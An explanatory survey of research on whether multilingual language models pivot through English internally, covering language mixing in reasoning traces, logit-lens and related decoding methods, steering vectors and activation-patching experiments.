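# Pivot languages inside multilingual language models and how they surface in reasoning

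## What a pivot language is and how reasoning models are trained

A pivot language is an intermediate language used to translate between two others, as when one interpreter translates Finnish into English and a second translates the English into Korean. Researchers who study multilingual language models use the term for an intermediate language that a model may use internally. For example, the question and answer may both be in Hindi while the computation between them is closer to English. Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, often in a different language from the question, which provides a visible counterpart to the internal pivot.

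*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a visible switch of language with an arithmetic problem. The question, in English, is how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3, 4 and 5. The model begins its reasoning trace (the text it writes before its answer) in English and calculates that the least common multiple of the three numbers is 60. It then switches to Chinese to look for multiples of 60 up to 100, and finds that 60 × 2 = 120 is too large. It returns to English and answers that there is one such number. The step that determines the count is in Chinese, though nobody asked for Chinese. The paper offers the trace as an illustration and does not name the model, so the example doesn't show how often this happens.

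Language mixing occurs when a reasoning trace contains text in a language other than the prompt's. It resembles code-switching by bilingual people, but *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) distinguishes the two because people switch languages intentionally and their switches carry meaning, while models switch unintentionally. Mixing occurs in more than one model. To study it, Lin and Jurgens (2026) collected about 7,000 reasoning traces from 15 models, covering 18 languages and 10 scripts, in *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*.

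### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, according to *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024), which this explanation follows. All languages share that vocabulary, and some tokens belong to several languages, such as "an", which is common in English, French and German.

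The model turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers in the smallest Llama-2 and 8,192 in the largest. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers, 32 in the smallest model and 80 in the largest. The vector that the model holds for one token position after a given layer is a hidden state. Each layer leaves the length of the vector alone and adds a correction to it:

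$$h_i^{(j)} = h_i^{(j-1)} + f_j\left(h_1^{(j-1)}, \ldots, h_i^{(j-1)}\right)$$

Here $h_i^{(j)}$ is the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $j$, and $f_j$ is the function layer $j$ has learned to compute from that position and all the positions before it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by the unembedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary token and so yields one score per token. The softmax then turns these scores into probabilities, making each token's probability proportional to $e$ raised to its score. A token that scores 2 points higher than another is therefore about seven times as probable.

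The model then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the whole stack again for the next one. A trace of five thousand tokens takes five thousand such passes, and at each one the model can pick a Chinese or an English token. A single Chinese token can therefore switch the language of the trace without any special mechanism, because Chinese text already in the trace makes more Chinese likely.

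A language model takes in and produces words, but its middle layers work with vectors. Wendler and colleagues describe it as an open problem how to tell whether such a vector corresponds to English, Estonian, Chinese or no language at all. One method, the logit lens, applies the unembedding matrix to a middle layer as if it were the last and checks which tokens rank highest. The language of those tokens is taken to be the model's latent language, but this is an inference. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied several such methods to the same hidden states, in up to 12 models and 27 languages, and found that the methods disagreed systematically about which language was present.

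### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

Models are trained in stages, and language plays a different role in each. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large amount of text. English made up 89.70% of Llama-2's pretraining corpus, German 0.17% and Chinese 0.13%, so there were nearly 700 English tokens for every Chinese one. English was therefore its dominant pretraining language, meaning the one with the largest share. Wendler and colleagues still count Llama-2 as multilingual because the corpus held two trillion tokens, so even Chinese accounted for 2.6 billion.

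A pretrained model continues text and needs further training to follow instructions. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect example responses and train the model to reproduce them, using the same next-token objective as in pretraining. The model learns to imitate the language of the examples too, so if their reasoning is in English, it learns to reason in English, and if a few of them contain Chinese, it learns some of that as well.

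Reinforcement learning uses scores instead of example answers. The model produces responses, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare responses, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and its predictions supply the scores for training the language model. Since the score depends on the text itself, it can shape wording in ways that nobody planned. The Indian Express' *ChatGPT's goblin problem* reports that OpenAI found mentions of goblins in ChatGPT's answers had risen by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the rise to a reward meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality, which scored answers mentioning goblins or gremlins higher than answers to the same problem without them.

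The method behind most reasoning models is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. It suits problems whose answers a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or a piece of code that must pass its tests. Write the response as a trace $z$ followed by an answer $a$. In its simplest form the reward is

$$r(z, a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a \text{ is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

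and $z$ does not occur on the right-hand side. Two responses that reach the correct answer, one after reasoning in Korean and the other after reasoning in English, earn exactly the same. The language of the trace can matter to the reward only indirectly, by making a correct answer more or less likely. The algorithms that developers use for this, among them Group-Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), differ in how they turn rewards into changes to the model, and the usual reward has this blind spot under all of them. A developer can close it by adding a separate reward for keeping to one language, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did for its reasoning model R1 after mixing appeared.

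Wang and colleagues point to the same gap in training to explain why the models they tested mixed languages in their traces but mostly gave the final answer in the language of the prompt. They argue that training signals generally apply to the answer and do not constrain the reasoning steps. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the pattern. They compared finished models and acknowledge that they did not trace the mixing back through the training process.

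A theoretical result is consistent with this. Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, proves that RLVR permits a model's chain of thought to drift without bound from ordinary language, while supervised fine-tuning does not. In Koller's experiments, drift arose specifically when RLVR trained a model on novel reasoning tasks that required behaviour the pretrained model could not already produce. "Drift" here means unusual, non-standard and seemingly nonsensical wording, which is stranger than a switch into fluent Chinese. The proof also doesn't establish which direction drift will take, so it doesn't explain why a model would switch to Chinese or English rather than Swahili.

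### Explicit and implicit pivoting

Long before reasoning models, people found that sending a problem through English can help. In explicit pivoting, a user translates the prompt into English, lets the model solve it, and translates the answer back, or simply tells the model to reason in English whatever the language of the question. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) notes that such translate-then-solve strategies are often effective for languages with few resources. The English stage is text, so anyone can read and correct it.

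In implicit pivoting, a model goes from a French prompt to a Chinese word in a single pass without writing any English, but its middle layers favour English tokens along the way. Many researchers and journalists already assumed this happened before Wendler and colleagues tested for it. Wendler and colleagues cite a 2023 claim that the machine thinks in English and translates the conversation into Estonian at the last moment.

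The claim that multilingual models pivot through English has a strong and a weak form, which are easily confused. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) describes the strong form, the Multilingual Workflow hypothesis, in which the model converts the input to English, reasons in English while drawing on multilingual knowledge, and then generates its output in the target language. In the weak form, which Wendler and colleagues prefer, the middle layers work in a concept space that belongs to no language but lies nearer to English than to the others. If either form is true, a model may carry English vocabulary, grammar and metaphor into its output in a language such as Estonian, and perhaps also, as Wendler and colleagues suggest, English-language ways of treating emotion or time.

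When a reasoning model receives a question in Hindi and writes its trace in English, it is pivoting explicitly, because the English is visible in the trace, even though the user didn't ask for it. An implicit pivot through English isn't enough to explain this. An ordinary chat model built on Llama-2 may favour English in its middle layers and still write French when the user writes French, because the last layers convert the result. Something further has to explain why the reasoning model's trace is also in English.

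### The reports about QwQ and o1

Language mixing reached the public through two products. In November 2024 the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba released QwQ-32B-Preview, an experimental reasoning model. The team trained it from an existing model, or backbone, called Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The first limitation listed on its model card is "Language Mixing and Code-Switching", with a warning that the model may switch languages unexpectedly. Qwen's earlier, longer wording also said that the mixing "reflects the model's broad knowledge base". The card gave no evidence for this explanation, and the later wording dropped it.

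The warning proved apt on 27 November, when the programmer Simon Willison asked the model, in English, to draw a pelican riding a bicycle as SVG code. Willison (2024) reports in *QwQ* that the model answered in Simplified Chinese and took 227 seconds to reach the picture. He mentions no such switch with his earlier English prompts in the same session, one about the letters in "strawberry" and one for a Python function.

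OpenAI's o1 drew far more attention. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning to perform complex reasoning, and it could produce a long chain of thought before replying. In early January 2025, users began posting examples of o1 reasoning in Chinese. One of them, Rishab Jain, noted on 9 January that none of the five or more messages in his conversation were in Chinese. TechSpot collected reports of o1 also reasoning in Persian and other languages, on tasks from simple counting to complex problems, before giving its final answer in English. OpenAI did not immediately explain the behavior when Gizmodo asked about it for *Why Does ChatGPT’s Algorithm ‘Think’ in Chinese?*

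Others offered explanations. Ted Xiao, a researcher at Google DeepMind, pointed to the training data, since AI companies buy expert-level reasoning examples in science, mathematics and coding from labelling firms, many of them in China. Clément Delangue, the head of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, wondered about the role of open datasets, a field Chinese developers then dominated. The engineer Rohan Paul thought that some languages might need fewer tokens or suit certain problems better. Tiezhen Wang, also of Hugging Face, compared the model with himself, saying that he does arithmetic in Chinese, where every digit is a single syllable, and uses English for topics like unconscious bias that he first learned about in English. Raj Mehta supposed that o1 works in a shared space of abstract concepts and reasons in whichever language maps most efficiently to the problem.

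If Xiao is right, the model learned to use Chinese by imitating examples, and a model trained without such examples should not do so. If Paul is right, reinforcement learning could lead a model to use Chinese without any Chinese examples, provided that Chinese traces reached correct answers more often. Wang's point about digits is harder to turn into a prediction, because a model processes tokens and gains nothing from using fewer syllables. Outsiders could not test these guesses on o1 itself. Luca Soldaini, a research scientist at the Allen Institute for AI, told TechCrunch that such observations on a deployed system were "impossible to back up", because outsiders cannot see how the company built it. Most of the evidence in the literature therefore comes from models with public weights, which let researchers read the hidden states and rerun the training.

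The anecdotes were also one-sided, because they came from people who wrote in English and were startled to see Chinese. In the open models that Wang and colleagues tested, English prompts mostly got English reasoning and Chinese prompts mostly got Chinese reasoning, while Arabic, French, Hindi and Japanese prompts got mixed-language reasoning that usually included English. The more common case is a model reasoning in English about a question asked in a third language.

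This raises three questions. Which language, if any, do the middle layers of a multilingual model favour? Does each language's share of the pretraining text determine which one they favour, or does something else? And when reinforcement learning lengthens a model's reasoning and the reasoning shifts to English, has the training exposed an existing preference or selected the language in which the model gets the most answers right? The third question is the hardest to settle because the dominant pretraining language is usually both the one the middle layers favour and the one in which the model scores best, so both explanations predict English reasoning. Their predictions differ only for a model whose middle layers favour one language but which answers most accurately in another.

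## How the logit lens finds English inside Llama-2

The best-known evidence that a language model pivots through English is Wendler and colleagues' experiment on Llama-2. That 2023 model is now mostly of historical interest, but researchers still apply the same method, the logit lens, to new models. Much of the debate about those models is over what the lens can measure.

### Treating a middle layer as the last

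Since every layer only adds a correction, the final hidden state equals any middle one plus all the corrections that come after it. In a model with $m$ layers, the state at the last position $n$ of the prompt is

$$h_n^{(m)} = h_n^{(j)} + \sum_{k=j+1}^{m} f_k\left(h_1^{(k-1)}, \ldots, h_n^{(k-1)}\right)$$

The logit lens leaves out the sum. It takes the hidden state after layer $j$, rescales it as the model would after its last layer, multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $U$ and applies the softmax:

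$$p^{(j)} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(U h_n^{(j)}\right)$$

When $j$ is the last layer, the result is the model's actual prediction. At an earlier layer, it is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers changed nothing. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the technique on the forum LessWrong in 2020. The technique needs no training because the model already contains the matrix.

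Wendler and colleagues illustrate the effect with a translation prompt for the smallest Llama-2. The prompt lists four French words with their Chinese translations, among them "neige" with 雪 (snow) and "montagne" with 山 (mountain). It then gives a fifth French word, "fleur", and stops where the Chinese translation should begin. The model's last layer ranks the correct next token, 花, first. When the lens decodes the middle layers, the top token is the English word "flower", although the prompt contains no English.

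### Choosing words that belong to one language

Because some tokens belong to several languages, the researchers needed prompts whose next word was obvious and could belong to only one language. They searched Llama-2's vocabulary for Chinese words, mostly nouns, that take up a single token and have an English translation that also takes up a single token. Chinese suited the purpose because many of its words fit in one token and it does not use spaces. The search left 139 words. For each of them, the probability of a language at layer $j$ is simply the probability of that language's token for the right answer:

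$$P(\text{Chinese}) = p^{(j)}(t_{\text{Chinese}}), \qquad P(\text{English}) = p^{(j)}(t_{\text{English}})$$

The two numbers don't have to add up to 1, because the other 31,998 tokens in the vocabulary also receive some probability. A layer can therefore favour neither language.

The researchers translated the same words into German, French and Russian and dropped those that begin with the same token as their English equivalent, such as French "photographier", which starts with "photo", just as "photograph" does. That left 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words. Most take several tokens, so they added up the probabilities of all the tokens that could start the word. For "flower", these include "fl" and "flow" as well as the whole word.

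The experiments then used three tasks. The translation task has the same form as the "fleur" prompt. In the repetition task, the prompt pairs each Chinese word with itself, and the model only has to copy the last one. The cloze task asks for a missing word based on its description, such as something that grows in gardens and that people often give as a gift. GPT-4 wrote these sentences in English, and DeepL translated them into the other languages. There were 353 prompts for translation into Chinese, and 139 each for the Chinese repetition and cloze tasks.

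English dominated Llama-2's pretraining text, so an English pivot ought to be easier to find here than in most models. On the translation and cloze tasks, the pattern was the same in the models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Neither the Chinese word nor its English equivalent had any noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. Around the middle, the English word's probability rose sharply and then declined, while the Chinese word's grew slowly, overtook it and rose steeply in the last five layers. German, French and Russian followed the same pattern, as did Chinese in Mistral-7B, a model from outside the Llama family. The exception was the Chinese repetition task, where the probabilities of the Chinese and English words rose together.

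The token that gains probability in the middle layers is the English word for the correct answer, so a general bias of those layers towards English vocabulary can't explain the result by itself. By that point the model represents the concept of a flower. It is less clear whether it has also selected English, because once the concept is in place, even a modest bias towards English in the unembedding matrix could make "flower" more probable than 花.

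### Entropy, token energy and the three phases

Two further measurements describe the hidden state as a whole. One is the entropy of the lens's token distribution, which measures how widely the probability is spread. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the maximum is about 15 bits, when every token is equally likely. An entropy of 1 bit corresponds to a choice between two equally likely tokens, and 2 bits to a choice among four.

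The other is token energy, which Wendler and colleagues devised to estimate how much of a hidden state the lens can register at all. The score of a token is the dot product of the hidden state with that token's row in the unembedding matrix. Any part of the state at right angles to every row adds zero to every score, so the lens misses it, though later layers may still use it. Strictly speaking, Llama-2 has no such part, because the rows of its matrix span every dimension of the space. They are unevenly spread, however. In the 70B model, a quarter of the principal components account for half of the rows' variance, and 54% of the components account for 80% of it. A hidden state can therefore point mostly in directions where there are few tokens. Token energy measures how far it does so:

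$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\frac{1}{v}\,\|\hat{U}h\|_2^2 \,/\, \|h\|_2^2}{\frac{1}{v^2}\,\|\hat{U}\hat{U}^\top\|_F^2}$$

Here $v$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and $\hat{U}$ is the unembedding matrix with every row scaled to length 1. The numerator is the average squared cosine between the hidden state and the token rows, and the denominator is the average squared cosine between pairs of token rows. A value of 1 means the state is as close to the tokens as they are to each other, and 0 means it is at right angles to all of them. At a token energy of 20%, the typical cosine between the state and a token is a fifth of that between two tokens.

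For translation into Chinese in the 70B model, the three measurements divide the 80 layers into three phases:

| Layers | Entropy | Token energy | Language the lens favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | none |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | low | rises to about 30% | Chinese |

Wendler and colleagues propose an explanation for each phase. In the first, the model processes its input, for example by joining tokens into words and words into larger units, and is not yet predicting the next token. In the second, the hidden state lies in a concept space, near the tokens that could express the concept in any language. The English tokens lie nearest because the model saw far more English in training. In the third, the model turns the concept into a word of the target language and discards information that does not help predict the next token, which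 would explain why token energy rises.

An example with invented numbers shows how English can rank first without the hidden state being English. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, one for language (negative for English, positive for Chinese) and one for a concept such as "flower". Let the unembedding row for the English word be (−0.6, 0.8) and the row for the Chinese word be (0.8, 0.6), so the English word points more strongly along the concept axis. The state (0, 10) has the concept but no language, yet it gives the English word a score of 8 and the Chinese word a score of 6, which makes English about seven times as probable. If later layers move the state to (5, 10), the English score falls to 5 and the Chinese score rises to 10. Across these layers, the lens would show English followed by Chinese, though the state never moved toward English.

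Wendler and colleagues conclude that English is a semantic pivot for Llama-2 rather than a purely lexical one, meaning that the model doesn't first translate "fleur" into "flower". Their main reason for preferring this weaker claim is the low token energy in layers 41 to 70, which implies that most of the hidden state points in directions that have little to do with any output token, English or otherwise.

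That reasoning supports the conclusion but doesn't settle it. Token energy reaches only about 30% in the last layers, where the model is certainly selecting a Chinese word. A state can evidently encode a particular word at low token energy, so 20% in the middle layers doesn't rule out that the state there encodes "flower". The measure also shows only that the rest of the state exists, not what it contains. Wendler and colleagues acknowledge that they have a limited understanding of the concept space's structure.

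### What the lens misses

The logit lens shows only the next-token prediction a hidden state would give if the model stopped at that layer. The state also holds information that later layers use in other ways, such as intermediate calculations that affect the output only indirectly, and this information appears in the lens as noise or not at all. If a model kept track of the prompt's language this way, the lens could show English while the state also recorded that the prompt was in Chinese.

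The logit lens applies a matrix suited to the last layer to every layer, which assumes that all layers encode information in the same way. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between scripts, points out that training never prepares the middle states for that matrix, so the resulting probabilities can be poorly calibrated, especially in early layers. For this reason, it analyzes only the last ten layers. It treats the results as a sign of what can be decoded, not as direct causal evidence. The nearly uniform distributions in the first 40 layers of Llama-2 are therefore weak evidence that no language dominates there, because the lens would also produce them from states it can't decode.

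In the repetition task, the English phase is weaker than in the other two, and for Chinese, the probability of the target word rises at least as early as that of the English one. Wendler and colleagues suspect that this is because all of their Chinese words are single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian words. A model that has a token for the whole word may have less need to go through English. But their Estonian results fit this explanation poorly. Only one of the 99 Estonian words is a single token, yet in the repetition task Estonian overtook English in the middle layers, much as Chinese did. In translation, Estonian showed the usual English phase.

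Later studies handle ambiguous tokens differently, so their numbers are hard to compare. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* adds up the probabilities of synonyms in 13 languages and applies a threshold of 0.1 to reduce false matches. *LinguaMap* (2026) joins the decoded word pieces into whole words and runs language-identification software on them. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) applies the lens to reasoning models. It can't separate Japanese from Chinese because they share many characters, so it reports tokens only as English or non-English.

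The three tasks are also very simple. In each, the model sees a few examples in a fixed format and then gives one word, usually a noun. Wendler and colleagues call the setting toy-like and chose it so that they would know the right answer in advance. But people use language models to write whole sentences, in which many of the words are articles, prepositions and conjunctions.

### Whole sentences and newer models

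Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, applied the logit lens to running text. They had four larger open models, including Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-2-27B, generate 720 sentences each from prompts in several languages. For every word a model wrote, they checked whether its English equivalent appeared among the tokens the lens decoded from the model's layers. When Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat on a lake, the words for "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in English first, but the grammatical words "du" and "le" did not.

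More generally, nouns and verbs often passed through English, while prepositions and articles rarely did in Llama-3.1-70B and Aya-23-35B. The Llama-2 experiment used mostly nouns, so its curves probably overstate how much English the lens would find in ordinary text. When the models wrote Mandarin, the share of words that passed through English was 71% in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, which had the broadest language coverage in training. In languages such as Dutch, part of the share comes from words spelled the same in English, like "water", because the method can't tell which language they belong to.

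Unlike Wendler and colleagues, Schut and colleagues conclude that models make their key word choices in an English-centred space rather than a language-neutral one, partly because of steering experiments that changed the hidden states. The lens results alone fit both interpretations, because the top token is the same whether a hidden state represents an English word or a concept close to that word.

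Other studies have found an English phase outside simple word tasks. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) reports that the hidden states of Llama-3 are often closest to English tokens when the input is Chinese text, arithmetic or computer code, and that these tokens match the input in meaning. This fits better with a shared space whose contents happen to lie near English words than with translation of the input, since a sum isn't written in any particular human language.

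The pattern also appears in newer models. *OpenSeal* (2026), a project to build language models for Southeast Asia, repeated the Chinese cloze test on two new 7B models at successive points in their training. Before layer 20, neither language had a meaningful probability. Across checkpoints, English was clearly dominant around layer 24, and Chinese took over in deeper layers. English probabilities were generally lower in the model trained on more varied multilingual data. *Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) locates an English default between 41% and 56% of the way through the layers of Gemma-3-4B, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, which is close to the halfway point where English appears in Llama-2-70B. The evidence comes mainly from copying hidden states between runs, and a logit-lens test supports it.

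The English signal is weaker in some models. When Bayazit and colleagues repeated the translation test without English as a source or target language, Llama-2-7B assigned a relatively high probability to the English word across its layers. The probability was lower in Aya-23-8B and lowest in Apertus-8B, the most multilingual of the three. The sequence that Wendler and colleagues described is therefore common in multilingual transformers but depends on the model.

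### Lenses that need training

One remedy for the lens's trouble with middle layers is to correct the hidden state before decoding it. The tuned lens does this by learning, for each layer, a matrix $A_j$ and a vector $b_j$ that turn the hidden state into an estimate of the final one:

$$p^{(j)}_{\text{tuned}} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(U\left(A_j h_n^{(j)} + b_j\right)\right)$$

Training adjusts $A_j$ and $b_j$ so that the resulting predictions match the model's final predictions as closely as possible. This usually gives more sensible results in early layers.

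Wendler and colleagues rejected the tuned lens because it is trained to match the model's final prediction, which can hide an English phase. In the "fleur" example, that prediction is 花. If the state in a middle layer corresponds to "flower", the training rewards a correction that converts it to 花, and the English phase disappears from the results. The tuned lens can show how early the answer is available, but it can't reliably show which language the answer is in at that point.

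Bayazit and colleagues compared the logit lens with the tuned lens on open-ended exam questions in ten non-English languages. They generated short continuations from the middle layers and used software to identify the language. The logit lens gave far more probability to English than the tuned lens, which shifted the results towards the language of the question. They think the tuned lens may partly replace the intermediate language with the final one, as Wendler and colleagues had feared.

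They also tried a method that doesn't decode tokens. For each layer, they fitted a separate bell-shaped distribution to the hidden states that texts in each language produce, then calculated which distribution a new hidden state most probably came from. This method, a Gaussian mixture model, found less English than the logit lens and more of the question's language. The gap was widest in moderately multilingual models such as Llama-3.1. Between half and three quarters of the way through these models' layers, the logit lens still found a good deal of English, while the mixture model already favoured the question's language.

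Each method's bias is a likely result of its design. The tuned lens is trained to reproduce the model's output, so it favours the output language. The mixture model is trained on hidden states grouped by input language, so it favours that language. Bayazit and colleagues attribute the logit lens's preference for English to the unembedding matrix, which they think retains an English bias that is absent from the geometry of the hidden states. If that is right, some of the English found in Llama-2 is an artifact of the logit lens. The lens probably doesn't account for all of it, because it finds much less English in Apertus, though the two models also have different unembedding matrices.

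*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduced a newer alternative, the Jacobian lens. It estimates how a small change in a middle state would change the final states at the current and later positions, averages this over a thousand texts, and uses the result to convert the middle state before decoding it. The averaging is meant to capture which words a state makes the model more likely to produce in general, not only the next word in one prompt. The Jacobian lens recovers meaningful words from some earlier layers where the logit lens gives no interpretable output, although roughly the first third of the layers remains noisy.

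The language of the texts used to fit a Jacobian lens can change the language it decodes, a problem the plain logit lens avoids because it isn't fitted on texts. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, fitted one Jacobian lens on English texts and another on Chinese texts, and applied both to the same hidden states. They gave Qwen3.5-9B a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the United Kingdom. At layer 26, the English-fitted lens decoded "London" and the Chinese-fitted lens decoded 伦敦, the Chinese name for London.

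Across 80 prompts, a lens fitted on English text and one fitted on Chinese text ranked different tokens first in 51–80% of cases in Qwen3.5-9B, depending on the layer. In Ministral-3-8B they differed in 64–100% of cases, while two lenses fitted on different texts in the same language differed in only 1–10%. On 39 of the 80 Qwen prompts, the English-fitted lens decoded mostly Latin script and the Chinese-fitted lens mostly Chinese characters. This split was less frequent with three times as many fitting texts. It did not occur on prompts whose answers were digits or proper nouns with the same expected token in both languages.

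He and colleagues use this finding to question the practice of inferring the language of a model's computation from decoded tokens, and they name the Llama-2 work as an example. Their experiments don't refute that work, because it used the plain logit lens, which isn't fitted on texts that could bias it. But they show that a single hidden state can be compatible with both the English and the Chinese word. In the London example, when they broke the two scores down into components learned from the unembedding matrix, the same component contributed most to both. It was also the largest for both lenses on 75% of prompts at that layer. When the two lenses disagreed on the top token, they had the same largest component in 44% of cases in Qwen and about 60% in Ministral.

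This pattern is roughly what one would expect if middle layers represented concepts and the choice between "London" and 伦敦 depended on small differences in how one decodes them. It offers some support for the semantic interpretation of the Llama-2 results and weakens the case for calling the concept space English. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that they have no correct answer to check the competing methods against. They compared only ways of decoding or classifying hidden states, in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and did not test how changing a hidden state affects what the model writes.

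## English or language-neutral concepts in the middle layers

Decoding a hidden state shows which words lie near it, but not whether the later layers use them. Researchers can test that by changing a hidden state while the model runs and checking whether the output changes as they predicted. Much of the evidence in a disagreement over what the middle layers represent comes from these interventions.

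Schut and colleagues defend the English-centred view that a model chooses the important words of its output in a space closest to English. Wendler and colleagues prefer a language-neutral view, in which the middle layers hold concepts that aren't themselves English, even though they decode as English.

The two views imply different results when researchers edit a model's hidden states. Suppose a researcher computes two changes meant to make the model mention animals in a French sentence, one from English texts and one from French texts. The changes should work about equally well if concepts are language-neutral, but the one from English texts should work better if the model chooses its words in English.

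### Steering with vectors from different languages

A change of this kind is a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to the hidden states to push the output toward a topic or property. The usual recipe subtracts the state for one word from the state for its opposite:

$$h^{(j)} \leftarrow h^{(j)} + \gamma v^{(j)}, \qquad v^{(j)} = h^{(j)}(\text{love}) - h^{(j)}(\text{hate})$$

Here $\gamma$ sets the strength of the push. The subtraction cancels what the two words have in common, such as being English verbs, and leaves a direction from "hate" to "love".

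Schut and colleagues tried such vectors on the four models whose sentences they had examined with the logit lens. For each of 72 target words, they wrote ten prompts and ten sentences in English, Dutch, French, German and Mandarin. The prompts leave the next word open. For example, "They adopted a" could continue with "animal" or "daughter". The researchers computed a topic vector for each word in each language from the sentences, and used a separate language vector to push the model toward the desired output language. They counted an attempt as successful if the model's sentence contained the target word and was not stuttering or incoherent.

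English vectors generally worked better than vectors from other languages, including the language the model was writing. Schut and colleagues argue that in a truly universal space, vectors from all languages would have worked about equally well. Their logit-lens results also contained a hint of planning in English. When Llama-3.1-70B continued the Dutch words "Ze telen hun eigen" (they grow their own), the English word "growing" appeared in its middle layers several tokens before the model wrote the Dutch verb "kweken".

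Another possible explanation for the steering result is that the English vectors were better measurements. These models were trained on far more English than Dutch, so their states for English sentences may separate animals from other topics more cleanly. A noisy Dutch vector would steer worse than a clean English one even in a language-neutral space. Schut and colleagues designed their prompts to be equally steerable in all five languages, but this doesn't make the vectors equally good.

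The vectors fit either view. Vectors for the same concept in different languages pointed in fairly similar directions, particularly in the early middle layers, and adding a language vector brought them closer together. They therefore seem to contain a shared part and a language-specific part. Schut and colleagues count the language-specific part as evidence against a universal space, but a language-neutral concept with a separate language label attached would produce much the same pattern.

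They also tested whether models store facts separately for each language. They took the hidden states for "the capital of Canada" and its Dutch equivalent, "hoofdstad van Canada", and mixed them in different proportions:

$$h_\alpha = \alpha\, h(\text{hoofdstad van Canada}) + (1-\alpha)\, h(\text{capital of Canada})$$

If each state is the sum of an Ottawa part and a language part, every mixture keeps the whole Ottawa part and only the language changes. Consistent with this, accuracy on the mixtures generally lay between the accuracies for the two languages, so the languages seem to share a representation of the facts. The models also leaned toward answering in English, which Schut and colleagues take as further support for an English-centred space. But a preference for English in the last layers, where the output words are selected, would have the same effect.

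### Copying states from one prompt into another

Activation patching tests more directly what a hidden state contributes. Researchers first run the model on a source prompt and save the hidden state at one position after one layer. They then run it on a different target prompt, and when it reaches the same layer, they overwrite the state there with the saved one:

$$h_{n_T}^{(j)}(T) \leftarrow h_{n_S}^{(j)}(S)$$

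Here $S$ and $T$ are the source and target prompts, and $n_S$ and $n_T$ are their last positions. The remaining layers run on the altered state. If the output now contains information that could only have come from the source prompt, the copied state carried it. Repeating the procedure at every layer shows at which layer that information first appears.

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, applied this method to translation prompts like those in the "fleur" example, using Llama-2-7B. In their illustration, the source prompt asks for the German word for "book" in Italian, and the target prompt asks for the French word for "lemon" in Chinese. The right continuation of the target prompt is 柠檬. They measured the results over 200 pairs of prompts, copying the state at the last token of the prompt, and found three ranges among the model's 32 layers, numbered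 0 to 31:

| Layer of the copied state | Most likely answer | What the copied state changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 ("lemon" in Chinese) | nothing |
| 12–16 | limone ("lemon" in Italian) | the output language |
| 17–31 | libro ("book" in Italian) | the output language and the concept |

A state from the layers in the middle row already carries the instruction to write Italian but does not yet contain the word to translate. The later layers pick up that word from earlier in the target prompt, where it is still "lemon". The model therefore settles the output language before the concept. This happens at about the depth where the logit lens starts to find English, so the state holds an instruction about Italian that the lens doesn't show. The order may depend on the task, since Dumas and colleagues note that parallel work on recalling facts found the opposite.

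These results fit two accounts of how the model translates. Either it represents the concept independently of language, or it represents the German word as such and has a separate way of translating for each pair of languages. To decide between them, Dumas and colleagues averaged hidden states across languages. If the state for German "Buch" is the sum of a part for the concept and a part for German, averaging over $k$ languages leaves the concept part whole:

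$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(z_{\text{BOOK}} + z_{\ell_i}\right) = z_{\text{BOOK}} + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}$$

If concept and language are inseparable, the average should be a jumble of five different words that the model can't translate.

For this experiment, they copied the states at the word to be translated rather than at the end of the prompt. They took the states for "book" in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian from prompts that asked for translations into Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean, and averaged them at each layer. In a prompt for translating "lemon" from French to Chinese, they then replaced the states for "lemon" with these averages, from a chosen layer through the last.

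With any starting layer from 0 to 15, the model gave the Chinese word for "book" a high probability, higher than when the states came from a single language. The probability did not rise when Dumas and colleagues averaged over different prompts but kept the same two languages, so the gain came from combining languages rather than from averaging itself. They found the same improvement in other models, including Llama-3-8B, Qwen-1.5-7B and Aya-23-8B.

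In a second test, they put averaged states into a prompt that asks for a dictionary definition, which requires more than one word of output. The model's definitions were about as good as, or slightly better than, those it wrote when given the word directly. To judge quality, they compared the definitions with ones from a multilingual dictionary, using a model that scores similarity of meaning.

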